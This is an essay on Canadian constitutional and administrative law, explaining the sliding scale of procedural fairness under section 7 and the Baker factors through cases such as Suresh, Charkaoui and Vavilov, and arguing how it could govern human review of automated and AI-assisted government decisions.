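# Canada's sliding scale of procedural fairness as a model for human review of AI decisions

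## Section 7, the duty of fairness and automated decisions

Section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the bill of rights added to Canada's constitution in 1982, protects life, liberty and security of the person. The state may take these away only through a fair process and under laws that meet certain basic standards. The Charter does not specify how much process is enough, so judges have worked that out case by case. They use what amounts to a sliding scale, in which the state owes more procedure when a person has more to lose. They apply much the same scale under an older, judge-made duty of fairness, which covers far more decisions.

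Both rules developed around decisions made by human officials. Some officials now use software that scores people, sorts their files or summarises the contents, and in some programs the software can make the decision without an official.

### The two steps of section 7

Section 7 gives everyone a right to "life, liberty and security of the person" and bars the state from depriving anyone of these "except in accordance with the principles of fundamental justice". The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 7*, the government's annotated guide to the provision, divides the analysis into two steps. A court first asks whether the state has deprived someone of one of the three interests. If it has, the court identifies the principle of fundamental justice at issue and decides whether the state respected it. There is no free-standing right to fundamental justice, so a person who loses something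 outside the three interests cannot rely on section 7, however unfair the procedure was.

The right to life applies when state action causes death or raises the risk of it. Liberty covers physical restraint, including imprisonment, a prisoner's move to a more restrictive setting, and an order to testify. It also covers a small sphere of deeply private choices. Security of the person covers interference with bodily integrity and serious psychological harm, which must go beyond ordinary stress. Anyone physically in Canada, citizen or not, can claim these protections.

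The claimant must also show a "sufficient causal connection" between the state's action and the loss. The connection must be real, not speculative, but the action need not be the only or main cause. Under that test, a person challenging a risk score would presumably not have to prove that the score alone decided the case.

Some of the principles at the second step concern the content of laws. For instance, a law that takes away liberty must not be arbitrary or grossly out of proportion to its aim. The procedural principles matter more for automated decisions. Outside criminal law, courts have recognised a right to an impartial decision-maker, a right to know and answer the case against you, and a right to written reasons that can support the decision. Where the consequences may be severe, the state may also have to disclose its evidence. The scope of each right depends on context, especially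 how badly the decision harms the person. Nobody has a right to a perfect process, and there is generally no constitutional right of appeal.

Courts can recognize new principles of fundamental justice. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Principles of Fundamental Justice* (2024) gives the test: the proposed principle must be a legal one, there must be significant societal consensus that it is fundamental to a fair legal system, and it must be precise enough to yield a workable standard. Anyone arguing that section 7 guarantees a human decision-maker as such would have to show that this guarantee meets the test.

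### The duty of fairness

Section 7 protects life, liberty and security of the person, which most official decisions do not affect. A shopkeeper who loses a licence is harmed, but section 7 usually does not apply. The duty of fairness covers many of these decisions. In *Cardinal v Dir. of Kent Inst* (1985), a case about prisoners in segregation, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the duty binds every public authority whose administrative decision affects an individual's "rights, privileges or interests". The duty does not apply to decisions of a legislative nature, such as general rules of policy.

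The duty of fairness applies broadly, but it can require little in minor matters. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the leading modern case on administrative law, the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada called the duty "eminently variable" and confirmed that some decisions need no reasons. Officials tend to owe written reasons where the process gives people a right to take part, where a refusal would seriously affect someone, or where the person can appeal. Those reasons can be modest. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Explaining application refusals* (2025) describes how the department now sends the officer's notes with the refusal letter.

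The constitutional duty of fairness does not always demand more than the common-law one. Hamish Stewart notes in *Procedural Fairness as a Principle of Fundamental Justice* that courts generally weigh the same factors under both, including the importance of the decision to the person. The difference is that a legislature can remove the common-law duty with express statutory words, but can remove the constitutional one only if the government justifies the limit or the legislature invokes the Charter's override clause.

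In *Ocean Port Hotel Ltd. v. Liquor Control and Licensing Branch (B.C.)* (2001), a hotel challenged a two-day suspension of its liquor licence. It argued that British Columbia's Liquor Appeal Board was not independent enough to punish it, because the board's members worked part-time on one-year appointments and the provincial cabinet could dismiss them at will. The province's Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court of Canada reversed that ruling because the legislature had chosen this kind of board and no constitutional right prevented it from doing so. It held that a court may not apply a common-law rule "in the face of clear statutory direction".

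The same reasoning would presumably apply to software. If a statute made a system's decision on a licence final and excused the agency from giving reasons, the licence-holder would probably have no complaint under the duty of fairness. A prisoner moved to stricter custody under a similar statute could still rely on section 7. However, a statute must use clear words to remove the duty of fairness. Courts generally infer from a silent or ambiguous statute that the legislature wanted a fair process, so a bare power to "use automated systems" should not be enough.

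### Section 1, section 33 and judicial review

Two other provisions let governments depart from section 7. The first, section 1, allows limits on Charter rights that the government can justify in a free and democratic society. A breach of section 7 is hard to justify this way. The Department of Justice Canada cites cases in which the Supreme Court suggested that only exceptional conditions, such as war, natural disaster or epidemic, could justify one. Other judgments are less strict, and in 2015 Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld a law under section 1 after finding a breach of section 7. Still, a government that breached section 7 by cutting procedural protections to save money would have difficulty justifying it.

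Section 33, the notwithstanding clause, lets Parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a statute will operate despite section 2 or sections 7 to 15 of the Charter. The declaration lapses after five years, but the legislature can renew it. The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33* describes the requirements for a declaration as purely formal, so the legislature need not give a reason or name the provisions that might breach rights. As of December 2024, the federal government had never used the clause, though several provinces had.

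In late November 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada held in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026) that Quebec had validly invoked the notwithstanding clause to protect Bill 21, its ban on religious symbols for certain public servants. The court also decided, by four to three according to *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (CBA National Magazine, 2026), that judges may still declare a law protected this way inconsistent with the Charter, though it made no such declaration about Bill 21. *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026) reports that lawyers expect the ruling to bring more challenges. The court will return to these declarations in March 2027, when it hears an appeal from Saskatchewan (Hartery, *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, 2026). A province could therefore use the clause to shield, for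 five years at a time, a statute that let a machine make decisions about liberty with almost no procedure. The statute would stay in force even if a judge declared that it breached section 7.

Where no override applies, a person who objects to an official decision usually seeks judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the official acted fairly and reasonably. Daly (2026) considers Canadian administrative law "not in a state of flux", and the framework from *Vavilov* still governs. That case concerned the Toronto-born son of two Russian spies. The Registrar of Citizenship had cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives, and the Supreme Court found the Registrar's reading of the statute unreasonable.

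Judges reviewing a decision normally ask whether it follows a logical chain of reasoning and makes sense in light of the law and the facts, rather than what they would have decided. They must accept any reasonable outcome, including one they dislike. On constitutional questions, however, the court gives its own answer. The Supreme Court of Canada's *The Standard of Review* (2019), a plain-language summary of the ruling, explains that a court should normally send a decision that fails review back to the original decision-maker, who may reach the same result again. Sending a decision back to software could achieve little, because a system that runs on fixed rules will return the same answer to the same file until somebody changes the rules, corrects the file or takes the decision away from it.

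### How a system enters a decision

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a system as an "automated decision system" if it replaces or assists human judgment in a decision about someone, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence. A system that decides alone counts as full automation, and one that gives an officer a single piece of information counts as partial automation. The directive, which binds most federal departments, covers both, even when the officer makes the final decision.

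**Fixed-rule systems** follow programmed steps that give the same output for the same input. If the software only applies a plain legal requirement, such as a minimum age of 18, the guide leaves it outside the policy because nobody exercised judgment. That exclusion does not extend to rules that officials wrote from their own experience. For example, an agency might automatically approve certain low-risk applications because its staff have found that they rarely cause trouble, and an officer might see only the files that the rules did not approve. Fixed-rule systems are the easiest kind to explain to the person affected, because someone can point to the rule that applied to them.

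With a **risk score**, the system estimates how likely something is and gives the officer a number or a category. The guide's example is software that estimates the probability that a financial transaction is fraudulent. The method may be as simple as a questionnaire with points for each answer, or it may be a statistical model with hundreds of inputs. Either way, the officer considers the score and makes the decision, but may not be able to explain what the score is based on.

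With machine learning, software derives its own sorting criteria from past files. The guide covers systems that sort applications by complexity using "machine-defined criteria", but not those that sort by age or province under rules in legislation. Sorting does not itself result in a refusal, but it can determine who reads a file and how closely, and the officer who receives the file may not know why it was sorted that way.

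A language model, which is software that produces text, can summarize an applicant's file for the officer or draft a recommendation. The officer formally makes the whole decision, but may have read only the model's account of the file and not the file itself. If that account leaves out a document, the officer can't tell from reading it. The guide treats a summary used to decide eligibility as part of the decision.

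Software might sort, score and summarise a single application before any official opens it, but a refusal would still carry an official's name.

### Forms of human review

"A human in the loop" can mean different arrangements. In the most familiar one, an official makes the final decision, using the system's output as one input. In another, the system decides and an official confirms the result before or after it takes effect. The two can look identical on an organisation chart, but confirming takes less effort, since the official can agree with a click but has to give a reason, and probably do some extra work, to disagree.

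In a third arrangement, the system decides and an official re-examines the case only if the person objects. This saves a good deal of labour when most decisions are uncontroversial, but it protects only people who know they can object and have some idea what to object to.

The last is an appeal to a separate body, which may hear the whole case afresh. In *Ocean Port*, an inspector suspended the hotel's licence, and the hotel appealed to the board, which considered the matter anew. Such a body can take evidence and reach its own conclusion on the facts, which a judge on judicial review normally will not do. But an appeal exists only where a legislature has created one.

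In any of these arrangements, the reviewer needs the authority to change the result, the information it rests on, and enough time to use both. An official who must clear forty files in a morning, with only a score beside each name, may have the authority but lack the information and time.

### The question

The sliding scale developed in disputes over what human officials had to do before they could detain someone, remove them from the country or take away a licence. It ties procedure to what the person stands to lose, and it has been flexible enough to cover very different officials and losses. There is good reason to think it can also determine what the state must disclose, what reasons it must give and what human review it must provide when an automated system makes or shapes the decision, because the person's loss is the same whether an officer or a machine made the mistake. But the stakes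 only indicate how much procedure someone deserves, and a fair procedure must also suit the kinds of mistakes the decision-maker makes. An officer who misreads a letter can read it again, whereas a scoring model may make the same mistake about thousands of people, none of whom can detect it from their own file.

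## How Canadian courts match procedure to the stakes

Judges decide how much procedure a person should get using a short list of factors from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, had spent years in Canada as a domestic worker without permanent status, and had four children there. After immigration authorities ordered her to leave, she asked to apply for permanent residence from inside Canada on humanitarian and compassionate grounds. Her lawyer sent supporting documents from her psychiatrist and a social worker.

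Lorenz, a junior officer, summarised the file and recommended refusing Baker's application. Caden, a senior officer, considered the summary and the documents, then refused the application in a letter that gave no reasons. Neither officer interviewed Baker, and she saw Lorenz's notes only because her lawyer asked for reasons. She argued that fairness entitled her to an interview, with notice of it to her children and their other parent. She also argued that it entitled her to reasons from Caden himself. The court decided the case under the duty of fairness and did not rule on her Charter arguments.

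### The five Baker factors

Courts look first at the nature of the decision and the process for making it. When an official works much as a judge does, finding facts about one person and applying a legal test to those facts, the procedure should come close to a trial. An official with wide discretion to weigh many considerations can use a looser procedure.

The next factor is the statute. An official owes more procedure if the statute provides no appeal or if the decision ends the matter, because nobody will get another chance to correct a mistake.

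The next factor is the importance of the decision to the person. The greater the impact on someone's life, the more stringent the protections, which is where the idea of a sliding scale comes from. The court's example was a professional's suspension, which can permanently damage a career, so this factor applies even when the person's liberty is not at risk.

A person may also have a legitimate expectation about how an agency will proceed. If the agency has promised a certain procedure, fairness requires it to follow that procedure. If it has led someone to expect a certain result, it may have to give them extra procedure before deciding otherwise, but the doctrine does not entitle them to that result. A department that announced that an officer would read every application presumably could not let software refuse applications that no officer had read.

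Finally, courts give weight to the agency's own choice of procedure, particularly where the statute leaves that choice to the agency or the agency has relevant expertise. For example, a department that handles a hundred thousand files a year knows better than a judge what it would cost to interview every applicant.

The court described the list as open-ended and assigned no weights. Some factors in Baker's case favoured a looser procedure. Officers had wide discretion, the exemption she wanted was an exception to the ordinary immigration rules, and the department did not interview everyone who applied for it. But she could not appeal and needed a judge's permission to seek judicial review, and the decision was exceptionally important to her and her family, which favoured a stricter procedure. She also argued that Canada had created a legitimate expectation by ratifying the United Nations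 Convention on the Rights of the Child, but the court disagreed. It held that the officers owed her more than the "minimal" fairness that a lower court had thought sufficient in such cases. However, they did not have to interview her or notify her family of an interview, because a full written application gave her a meaningful opportunity to make her case.

She had more success with her claim that she was owed reasons. Canadian law had traditionally imposed no general duty to explain administrative decisions, but the court now recognised one for decisions as important as hers. It accepted that officials who must write reasons tend to think more carefully, and that people need reasons in order to challenge a result. Critics had warned that such a duty would add cost and delay and make officials less candid. The court responded by allowing informal documents to serve as reasons, and it accepted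 Lorenz's notes as the reasons in this case.

The court then overturned the decision because of Lorenz's notes. They linked Baker's psychiatric illness, her training as a domestic worker and the number of her children to a prediction that she would burden the welfare system for life, although her psychiatrist had written that she could return to work with treatment. The court found that an informed observer would see bias. Caden had taken the final decision, but the duty to be impartial also covered Lorenz because it applies to every officer who plays a significant part. A language model that summarises files for an officer has the same role in the process as Lorenz had.

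### Suresh and the risk of torture

Three years later, in *Suresh v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada used the same factors to decide what section 7 requires. The Court explained that the principles of fundamental justice and the duty of fairness are not identical but share the same foundations. A court can therefore use the Baker factors to help interpret section 7, although the factors do not become part of the constitution.

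Manickavasagam Suresh was a refugee from Sri Lanka. Canada's intelligence service believed that he was a member of and fundraiser for the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, an armed group whose members faced torture in Sri Lanka. The government detained him in 1995 and began deportation proceedings. Because he was a refugee, the immigration minister could deport him only after declaring him a danger to Canada's security. Suresh sent the minister written submissions and evidence. An official sent her a memorandum recommending the declaration, and she made it largely on that basis. Suresh did not see the memorandum, so he could not answer it.

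The court found that the nature of the decision called for neither especially strong nor especially weak safeguards. It resembled a judicial decision in some ways, but the minister also had to predict future danger, which requires discretion. The structure of the statute strongly favoured more procedure. Parliament had set out extensive procedures for the earlier stage, at which a judge reviewed the government's security allegations, but none for the minister's declaration, which required no hearing or reasons and allowed no appeal. The importance of the decision also favoured more procedure. Deportation has serious personal and financial consequences for anyone, and the risk of torture called for "even more substantial protections".

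On Suresh's expectations, the court reasoned that a government that had signed the Convention against Torture must intend to follow its plain meaning, and so had to let him show that he was at risk of torture. This is in some tension with *Baker*, where ratifying a different treaty created no expectation. The court gave the minister some deference because she was free to choose her own procedure, but said it had to reconcile that deference with what Suresh stood to lose.

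The Court required a written procedure with fairly strong disclosure, but not an oral hearing. The minister had to give Suresh the material she was relying on, including memoranda from her own staff, unless privilege or a similar reason, such as protecting secret security documents, justified withholding it. He could then reply in writing and present his own evidence on the danger he posed and the risk of torture. If she relied on a promise by Sri Lanka not to torture him, he could argue that the promise was worth little.

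The minister also had to give Suresh written reasons of her own. This was more than the court had required in *Baker*, where a subordinate's notes served as the reasons for the refusal. The court described Gautier's memorandum to the minister as "more like a prosecutor's brief" and did not accept it as her reasons.

A refugee whom the minister considers dangerous gets these protections only after making a prima facie case, which means presenting enough evidence to show that torture is a real possibility without yet proving it. Suresh had done so. The government argued that section 1 justified the missing procedure, but the Supreme Court of Canada saw no connection between the aim of removing dangerous people and the refusal to hear them fairly first. It sent the case back to the minister.

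### Oral hearings and lawyers

Suresh faced torture and still had no right to speak to the person deciding his case. Refugee claimants had won an oral hearing 17 years earlier, in *Singh v. Minister of Employment and Immigration* (1985). An immigration officer had questioned each claimant under oath, a committee had read the transcript and advised the minister, and the minister had rejected the claim. The claimants could ask the Immigration Appeal Board to reconsider, but it would hold a hearing only if the papers already suggested that the claim would probably succeed. They had to show that the minister was wrong without knowing what information he had relied on.

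All six judges found for the claimants. Three relied on the Canadian Bill of Rights, an older federal statute. The other three, in an opinion by Justice Bertha Wilson, relied on section 7 of the Charter. Wilson held that security of the person includes freedom from the threat of physical punishment, so Canada could not send someone back to possible persecution without fundamental justice. She accepted that written submissions might be enough in some cases, but held that the decision-maker must hear the person when credibility was seriously in question. The government had pointed to the burden of holding so many hearings, and Wilson answered that the Charter's guarantees would be illusory if administrative convenience could override them.

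A refugee claim often depends on whether an official believes one person's account of events that nobody else in Canada saw. Suresh's case depended more on intelligence reports and conditions in Sri Lanka, which he could contest in writing. So when a court decides between a hearing and a written reply, the kind of question the official must answer seems to matter at least as much as the gravity of the loss.

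Whether someone gets a lawyer at public expense also depends on how hard the hearing would be without one. In *New Brunswick (Minister of Health and Community Services) v. G. (J.)* (1999), a province had temporary custody of a woman's three children and asked a court to extend it for up to six months. She could not afford a lawyer, and New Brunswick's legal aid program did not pay for one in temporary custody cases. She would have had a full hearing before an independent judge, with notice of the evidence. But the hearing was scheduled for three days, the province planned to file 15 affidavits, including two expert reports, and every other party had a lawyer.

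The Supreme Court held that taking a child from a parent's custody seriously interferes with the parent's psychological integrity, and so with security of the person. To decide whether the parent needs a lawyer, a judge considers the seriousness of the interests, the complexity of the proceedings and the parent's ability to present the case alone. If the hearing would be unfair without a lawyer and the parent cannot get one any other way, the judge must order the government to provide one. New Brunswick argued under section 1 of the Charter that it needed to control its legal aid budget, but the court found the saving far too small to justify an unfair hearing.

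The test therefore depends as much on the person's ability to use a procedure as on what they could lose. A confident parent facing a short, simple hearing might have no right to a free lawyer, even with the same child at stake. Someone who receives a statistical model's validation report but doesn't know how to read it is in a position similar to the mother's.

### Secret evidence and special advocates

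*Suresh* allowed the minister to withhold secret security material but did not settle how much. The Supreme Court of Canada considered that question in *Charkaoui v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2007). Two federal ministers had signed certificates declaring Adil Charkaoui, Hassan Almrei and Mohamed Harkat inadmissible to Canada because of alleged involvement in terrorism. A certificate led to detention and, if a Federal Court judge found it reasonable, to removal from Canada, with no appeal.

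An independent judge examined the government's case, as a judge had done at the earlier stage of Suresh's proceedings. But the judge had to keep secret any information whose disclosure would harm national security, and could still rely on it. The men might learn part of the case against them, or almost none of it.

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for a unanimous court, said that a fair hearing requires an independent and impartial judge, a decision based on the facts and the law, and the right to know and answer the case against you. The certificate scheme provided an independent judge, but it denied the men knowledge of the case, which also undermined the judge's ability to decide on all the relevant facts. Federal Court judges had no power to gather evidence themselves, as judges in an inquisitorial system do. Nor could the men expose weaknesses in the government's evidence, as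 the other side does in an adversarial system, because they could not see it. A conscientious judge might therefore decide on only part of the evidence without realising it.

The Supreme Court of Canada held that the government must either give the person the necessary information or find a "substantial substitute" for it. The scheme did neither, so it breached section 7. Under section 1, the court accepted that protecting intelligence sources was an important aim and that secrecy served it. The government still lost because it could have protected its secrets with less damage to the men's rights, notably by using special counsel with access to the secret evidence, as Canada and other countries had already done. The court gave Parliament a year to replace the procedure.

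Parliament responded in 2008 by creating special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence, attend the closed hearings, cross-examine the government's witnesses and argue for the release of more information. They protect the person's interests but are not the person's lawyer. Once they have seen the secret material, they need the judge's permission to communicate with anyone about the case, including the person.

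Later that year the court heard a second appeal by Charkaoui, after the intelligence service had destroyed notes of its interviews with him and kept only summaries. According to *2008 SCC 38*, a summary by the Asper Centre, a constitutional rights centre at the University of Toronto, the court found that this had deprived the reviewing judge of relevant evidence. The court required the service to keep and produce its notes, and the judge would decide what the person could see. The government had resisted comparisons with criminal procedure, where prosecutors owe full disclosure. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the court replied that the severity of the impact on the person matters more than the formal area of law.

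Special advocates also changed the judge's work. In *Almrei (Re)* (2009), the Federal Court considered whether a judge still had to verify all the information in the file when the ministers and the special advocates agreed that some of it was irrelevant. The court saw the situation as different from the second *Charkaoui* appeal because a special advocate could now examine the material on the person's behalf.

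Harkat challenged the new scheme, and in *Canada (Citizenship and Immigration) v. Harkat* (2014) the Supreme Court upheld it but read in strong conditions. The person must always receive an "incompressible minimum" of information, usually in summaries, that is enough to give meaningful instructions to their own lawyers and guidance to the special advocates. If the government cannot disclose that much without endangering national security, it must withdraw the evidence, even if the certificate then fails. Judges should also be generous in letting special advocates communicate. But the court allowed the government to rely on summaries of intercepted conversations even though the intelligence service had destroyed the originals.

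Civil liberties groups thought this was too little. *Secrets, fair play and fighting blindfolded* (2014), published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association after the ruling, argued that the limits on communication make it very hard for special advocates to prepare, and leave the person trying to prove a negative with incomplete information. The objection is strong because a special advocate may see from the secret file that the government places Harkat at a certain meeting, but only Harkat can say where he was that day, and asking him might reveal the source. A judge's permission to communicate helps only when the advocate can frame a question that doesn't reveal secret information. Special advocates are much better suited to finding inconsistencies within the government's evidence than to finding what it left out.

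### The standard of proof in prison discipline

The cases so far concern how a person takes part in a decision, but the Supreme Court of Canada's *John Howard Society of Saskatchewan v. Saskatchewan (Attorney General)* (2025) concerned how sure the decision-maker must be. In Saskatchewan, a panel heard charges against prisoners accused of major disciplinary offences. It could convict if it thought guilt more likely than not, and could then order up to 10 days of segregation or take away up to 15 days of earned remission (time off a sentence). The John Howard Society, a charity that works with prisoners, argued that the constitution required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It lost in the lower courts but won in the Supreme Court, six to three.

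The majority decided the case mainly under section 11(d) of the Charter, which guarantees the presumption of innocence to anyone charged with an offence. It overruled the court's 1990 holding that section 11 did not cover prison discipline of this kind because neither segregation nor lost remission counted as imprisonment. It found that both do, since segregation takes away most of a prisoner's remaining freedom of movement and human contact, and lost remission means more days in prison. Section 11(d) therefore applied and required the criminal standard of proof.

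Chief Justice Richard Wagner added that the regulation would have breached section 7 even if section 11 had not applied. *SCC extends Charter-guaranteed presumption of innocence to inmate discipline proceedings* (Schmitz, 2025) reports that Wagner found a residual presumption of innocence in section 7, which requires the criminal standard where the state both makes a moral judgment about someone and punishes them with a severe loss of liberty. The government wanted quick hearings, but it could not justify the regulation under section 1 because it could have them under the criminal standard, which federal prisons already used. Justice Suzanne Côté, dissenting, accepted that the prisoners' liberty was at stake under section 7 but saw no reason to import the criminal standard into proceedings she considered administrative.

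This part of section 7 works more like an on/off rule than a sliding scale. It applies only when the state imposes a severe loss of liberty as punishment for wrongdoing. The Society's lawyer, Pierre Hawkins, told Schmitz that the ruling would therefore have little effect outside prison discipline. A prisoner moved to stricter custody because of a security score may lose just as much freedom, but the prison is managing risk and has not accused the prisoner of an offence, so *John Howard* probably does not apply. The majority also left open whether minor disciplinary offences fall under section 11.

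### Reasons that reflect the consequences

*Baker* determined when officials must give reasons, while the 2019 *Vavilov* ruling deals more with how good those reasons must be. The majority held that reasons "must reflect the stakes" for the person. If a decision has particularly harsh consequences, such as a threat to someone's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood, the official must explain why it still best reflects what the legislature intended.

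In practice, an official can probably refuse a camping permit in one sentence, but an official who orders a man with a sick child to leave the country must address how his removal would affect the child. The reasons need not answer every argument or read like a court judgment, but they must respond to the person's main points. If they don't address severe consequences, a court may find the decision unreasonable on judicial review, even if the official followed every procedural step.

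*Vavilov* applies this requirement through the ordinary law of judicial review, so a person can rely on it without showing a loss of life, liberty or security of the person. Someone who loses a livelihood can therefore use it, although section 7 generally does not protect the practice of a profession. A legislature can limit this requirement more easily than it can limit section 7, but the requirement may be more useful for automated decisions. A score that places an applicant in the riskiest tenth of the population, however accurate, does not explain why this applicant should lose a home.

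### The protections side by side

The table lists the Supreme Court's requirements for participation in each case. "Not in dispute" means the court did not have to decide the point, so the person may well have had the protection already. The table omits *John Howard* because that case dealt only with the standard of proof.

| Case and interest | Notice | Disclosure | Hearing | Counsel | Reasons |
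|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Baker* (1999): staying in Canada with her children (duty of fairness only) | No notice of an interview, since none was necessary | Not in dispute | Written application is enough | Not in dispute | Written; a junior officer's notes are enough |
| *Singh* (1985): protection from persecution abroad | Must know the case to meet | Enough to answer the minister's case | Oral, where credibility is seriously in question | Not in dispute | Not in dispute |
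| *G. (J.)* (1999): custody of a child | Not in dispute | Not in dispute | Court hearing, already provided | State-funded, if the hearing would otherwise be unfair | Not in dispute |
| *Suresh* (2002): protection from torture abroad | Must know the case to meet | The minister's material, including staff memoranda, subject to privilege and security | Written reply is enough | Not in dispute | Written, from the minister personally |
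| *Charkaoui* (2007): freedom from detention and from removal to danger | Must know the case to meet | The necessary information or a substantial substitute | Before an independent judge, already provided | Special counsel suggested as a less harmful alternative to full secrecy | Not in dispute |
| *Harkat* (2014): the same interests | Must know the essence of the case | A minimum that the government cannot reduce, usually in summaries | Before a judge, partly closed | Own lawyers, plus special advocates for the secret evidence | Not in dispute |

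Severity alone doesn't determine how much procedure a person gets. Suresh faced possible torture, the most severe outcome in the table, but got only an exchange of documents with a minister. The mother in *G. (J.)* faced up to six more months without her children, a terrible but recoverable loss, and she got a judge, a three-day hearing and a lawyer whom the province had to pay for.

### Severity as one factor among several

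"Sliding scale" partly describes what courts do. In *Suresh*, the risk of torture increased the procedural protection the minister had to provide. But severity mostly affects how much protection a person gets overall, while other considerations do more to determine which protections they get. Courts require oral hearings when they doubt that written evidence can settle credibility, and lawyers when the person could not otherwise take part effectively in the hearing. Anyone who wants to build a table matching losses to safeguards for automated systems would first have to decide what the software is likely to get wrong.

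State interests also weigh against requiring more procedure. In *Suresh* the court deferred somewhat to the minister's choice of procedure because she had to make difficult predictions about security. Such deference is slightly odd in constitutional law because it gives the body under review some say in what the constitution requires of it. It makes more sense for a tribunal that has spent decades refining its hearings than for a minister who had no procedure, and the court gave the minister's choice little effect.

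Under *Charkaoui*, the government may rely on national security when a court decides what form a fair process should take, but not to excuse a process that falls short of fundamental justice. The person must be able to know and answer the case against them, or someone must be able to do much the same on their behalf. *Harkat* later described the minimum the person must be told.

The minimum procedure required still depends on the setting. *Charkaoui* refers to an independent judge, yet Suresh's case went back to the same minister. The Department of Justice Canada also notes that courts do not treat notice and participation as constitutional requirements in every case. In *R. v. Rodgers* (2006), for example, the Supreme Court allowed judges to authorise DNA samples from certain convicted offenders without telling them beforehand. Courts therefore hold firmly to the minimum when someone faces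 long detention or removal to danger, and much less firmly when the intrusion is brief. The minimum also applies only where section 7 does, and whether section 7 covers deportation by itself or the loss of a benefit is a separate question.

### Balancing under section 7 or section 1

Lawyers disagree about whether the state's interests belong in this analysis. Canadian courts have usually considered at least some of them when defining fundamental justice, rather than deciding what a fair process requires by looking only at the person and then letting the government justify any shortfall under section 1. In *Suresh* the Supreme Court described its task under section 7 as "essentially one of balancing". Elsewhere it has said that striking the right balance is not itself a principle of fundamental justice, although judges must balance individual and social interests to define those principles.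 Public costs unrelated to any such principle, like the price of health care, belong under section 1.

The law professor Kent Roach objects to the broader versions of this. In *Section 7 of the Charter and National Security* (about 2012), he argues that judges who balance within section 7 may avoid section 1, which requires the state to show that a measure is rationally connected to a precise aim and that no less harmful means would achieve it. His main example is *Suresh*. Alongside its procedural rulings, the court held that Canada should generally not deport people to torture, but said exceptional cases could be justified under either section. Roach thinks that this and other harsh results came less from real balancing than from deference to the government on security and from the weaker status of non-citizens.

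The best reply is that section 1 has never been a very practical place to weigh ordinary public interests. In an early Charter case in 1985, the court suggested that only exceptional conditions could justify a breach of section 7. If that is right, a judge who excludes every state interest from section 7 might have to strike down sensible limits on procedure, such as the privilege that protects a lawyer's advice to the minister. Judges would probably respond by defining fair process more narrowly. Roach considers the 1985 suggestion premature, and the argument seems to need this, because the more realistic section 1 is as a defence, the less reason there is to weigh the state's interests anywhere else.

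*Charkaoui* supports Roach on this point. The court refused to let security excuse the procedure under section 7, so the government had to defend total secrecy under section 1. It failed because special counsel could protect the same secrets with less harm. *Suresh* shows that balancing within section 7 can also produce decent procedure, but the minister never had to show that she had looked for alternatives.

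The choice between section 7 and section 1 affects who has to prove what. A claimant must establish a breach of section 7, and the government must justify a limit under section 1. Suppose an agency detains someone partly because of a commercial risk model and refuses to disclose how the model works, citing the vendor's trade secrets. If a judge relies on the vendor's interest to narrow the disclosure that section 7 requires, the detainee has to explain why a summary is not enough, perhaps without having seen anything else. If the judge considers that interest under section 1 instead, the agency has to explain why it could not have let an independent expert examine the model in confidence.

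## The case for applying the courts' scale to AI, case by case

When a government starts using software to decide who gets a benefit or who may stay in the country, the simplest position is that it owes people the same procedural fairness as before. Judges would keep applying the Baker factors and section 7 case by case, treating the software as part of the circumstances. Someone who may face torture abroad needs to know the case against them, whether an official or a program prepared it.

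### Rules that do not depend on the tool

A judge may not need to know which tool an official used. In *Horvath v. Canada*, decided in November 2026, the Federal Court reviewed a decision by the Refugee Protection Division, a branch of the Immigration and Refugee Board, to strip a man of his refugee status over an alleged harassment conviction in Hungary. The Division had quoted a nonexistent Federal Court judgment as saying that Canadian courts consistently treat criminal harassment as a serious crime. Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* that nobody raised AI in court, and the man's lawyer attributes the mistake to carelessness. Justice Angus Grant would have forgiven a missing citation to a real case, but this quotation appeared to settle the main question, so he sent the matter back. He could have written the same judgment if a chatbot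 had invented the quotation.

A rule that covered only AI would not have helped this man. It would also encourage arguments about whether a spreadsheet counts as AI, and let an agency change its obligations by changing its software.

A neutral rule still lets judges consider how a particular tool fails. In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), the government used photo comparisons to argue that two women with refugee status as Somalis were really Kenyans who had entered Canada on study permits. The women replied that the matches probably came from facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women. The Federal Court overturned the decision against them, mainly because the decision-maker had not adequately explained the refusal to look into their claim. *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, a 2023 post by the legal scholar Paul Daly on Administrative Law Matters, treats the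 case as an example of judicial review working as it should.

Judges can also act without waiting for a legislature, as the Supreme Court did in *Baker* when it recognised a duty to give reasons. In the next suitable case, a judge who thought a model's error rate was relevant could order the agency to disclose it, while a statute requiring disclosure might take years.

Where section 7 of the Charter applies, the agency must follow fair procedure even if a statute excludes it, unless the government justifies the exclusion under section 1 or the legislature overrides section 7. An internal policy on AI offers much less security, because the government that wrote it can withdraw it.

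### Reasons for an output nobody can explain

Paul Daly, in *Artificial Administration* (2019), argued that most of the conflict between administrative law and AI systems comes from the systems' opacity. He accepted that they could improve the accuracy and efficiency of decisions, and thought that engineers could avoid much of the conflict by designing them to meet the law's existing standards of justification, transparency and intelligibility.

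Lang (2021), in *Reviewing Algorithmic Decision Making in Administrative Law*, is less hopeful about the engineering. Lang gives the example of a deep learning model (a kind of machine learning built from many layers of calculation) that has learned to recognise ducks. A person would look at the bill and feathers, but the model may rely on the landscape behind the bird combined with other features no one would think to check. If nobody can say why a deep learning model rejected an application, either the agency must stop using it or the courts must accept something less than reasons.

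Lang likes neither option, but suggests the answer could vary with the stakes. For a minor decision, it might be enough to explain in general terms how the system works and what range of results it produces. But Lang would not let agencies weaken the duty to give reasons merely to save time. Lang also says officials should not write plausible reasons for an output nobody understands, and thinks it may be better to tell the person that an inexplicable system was involved.

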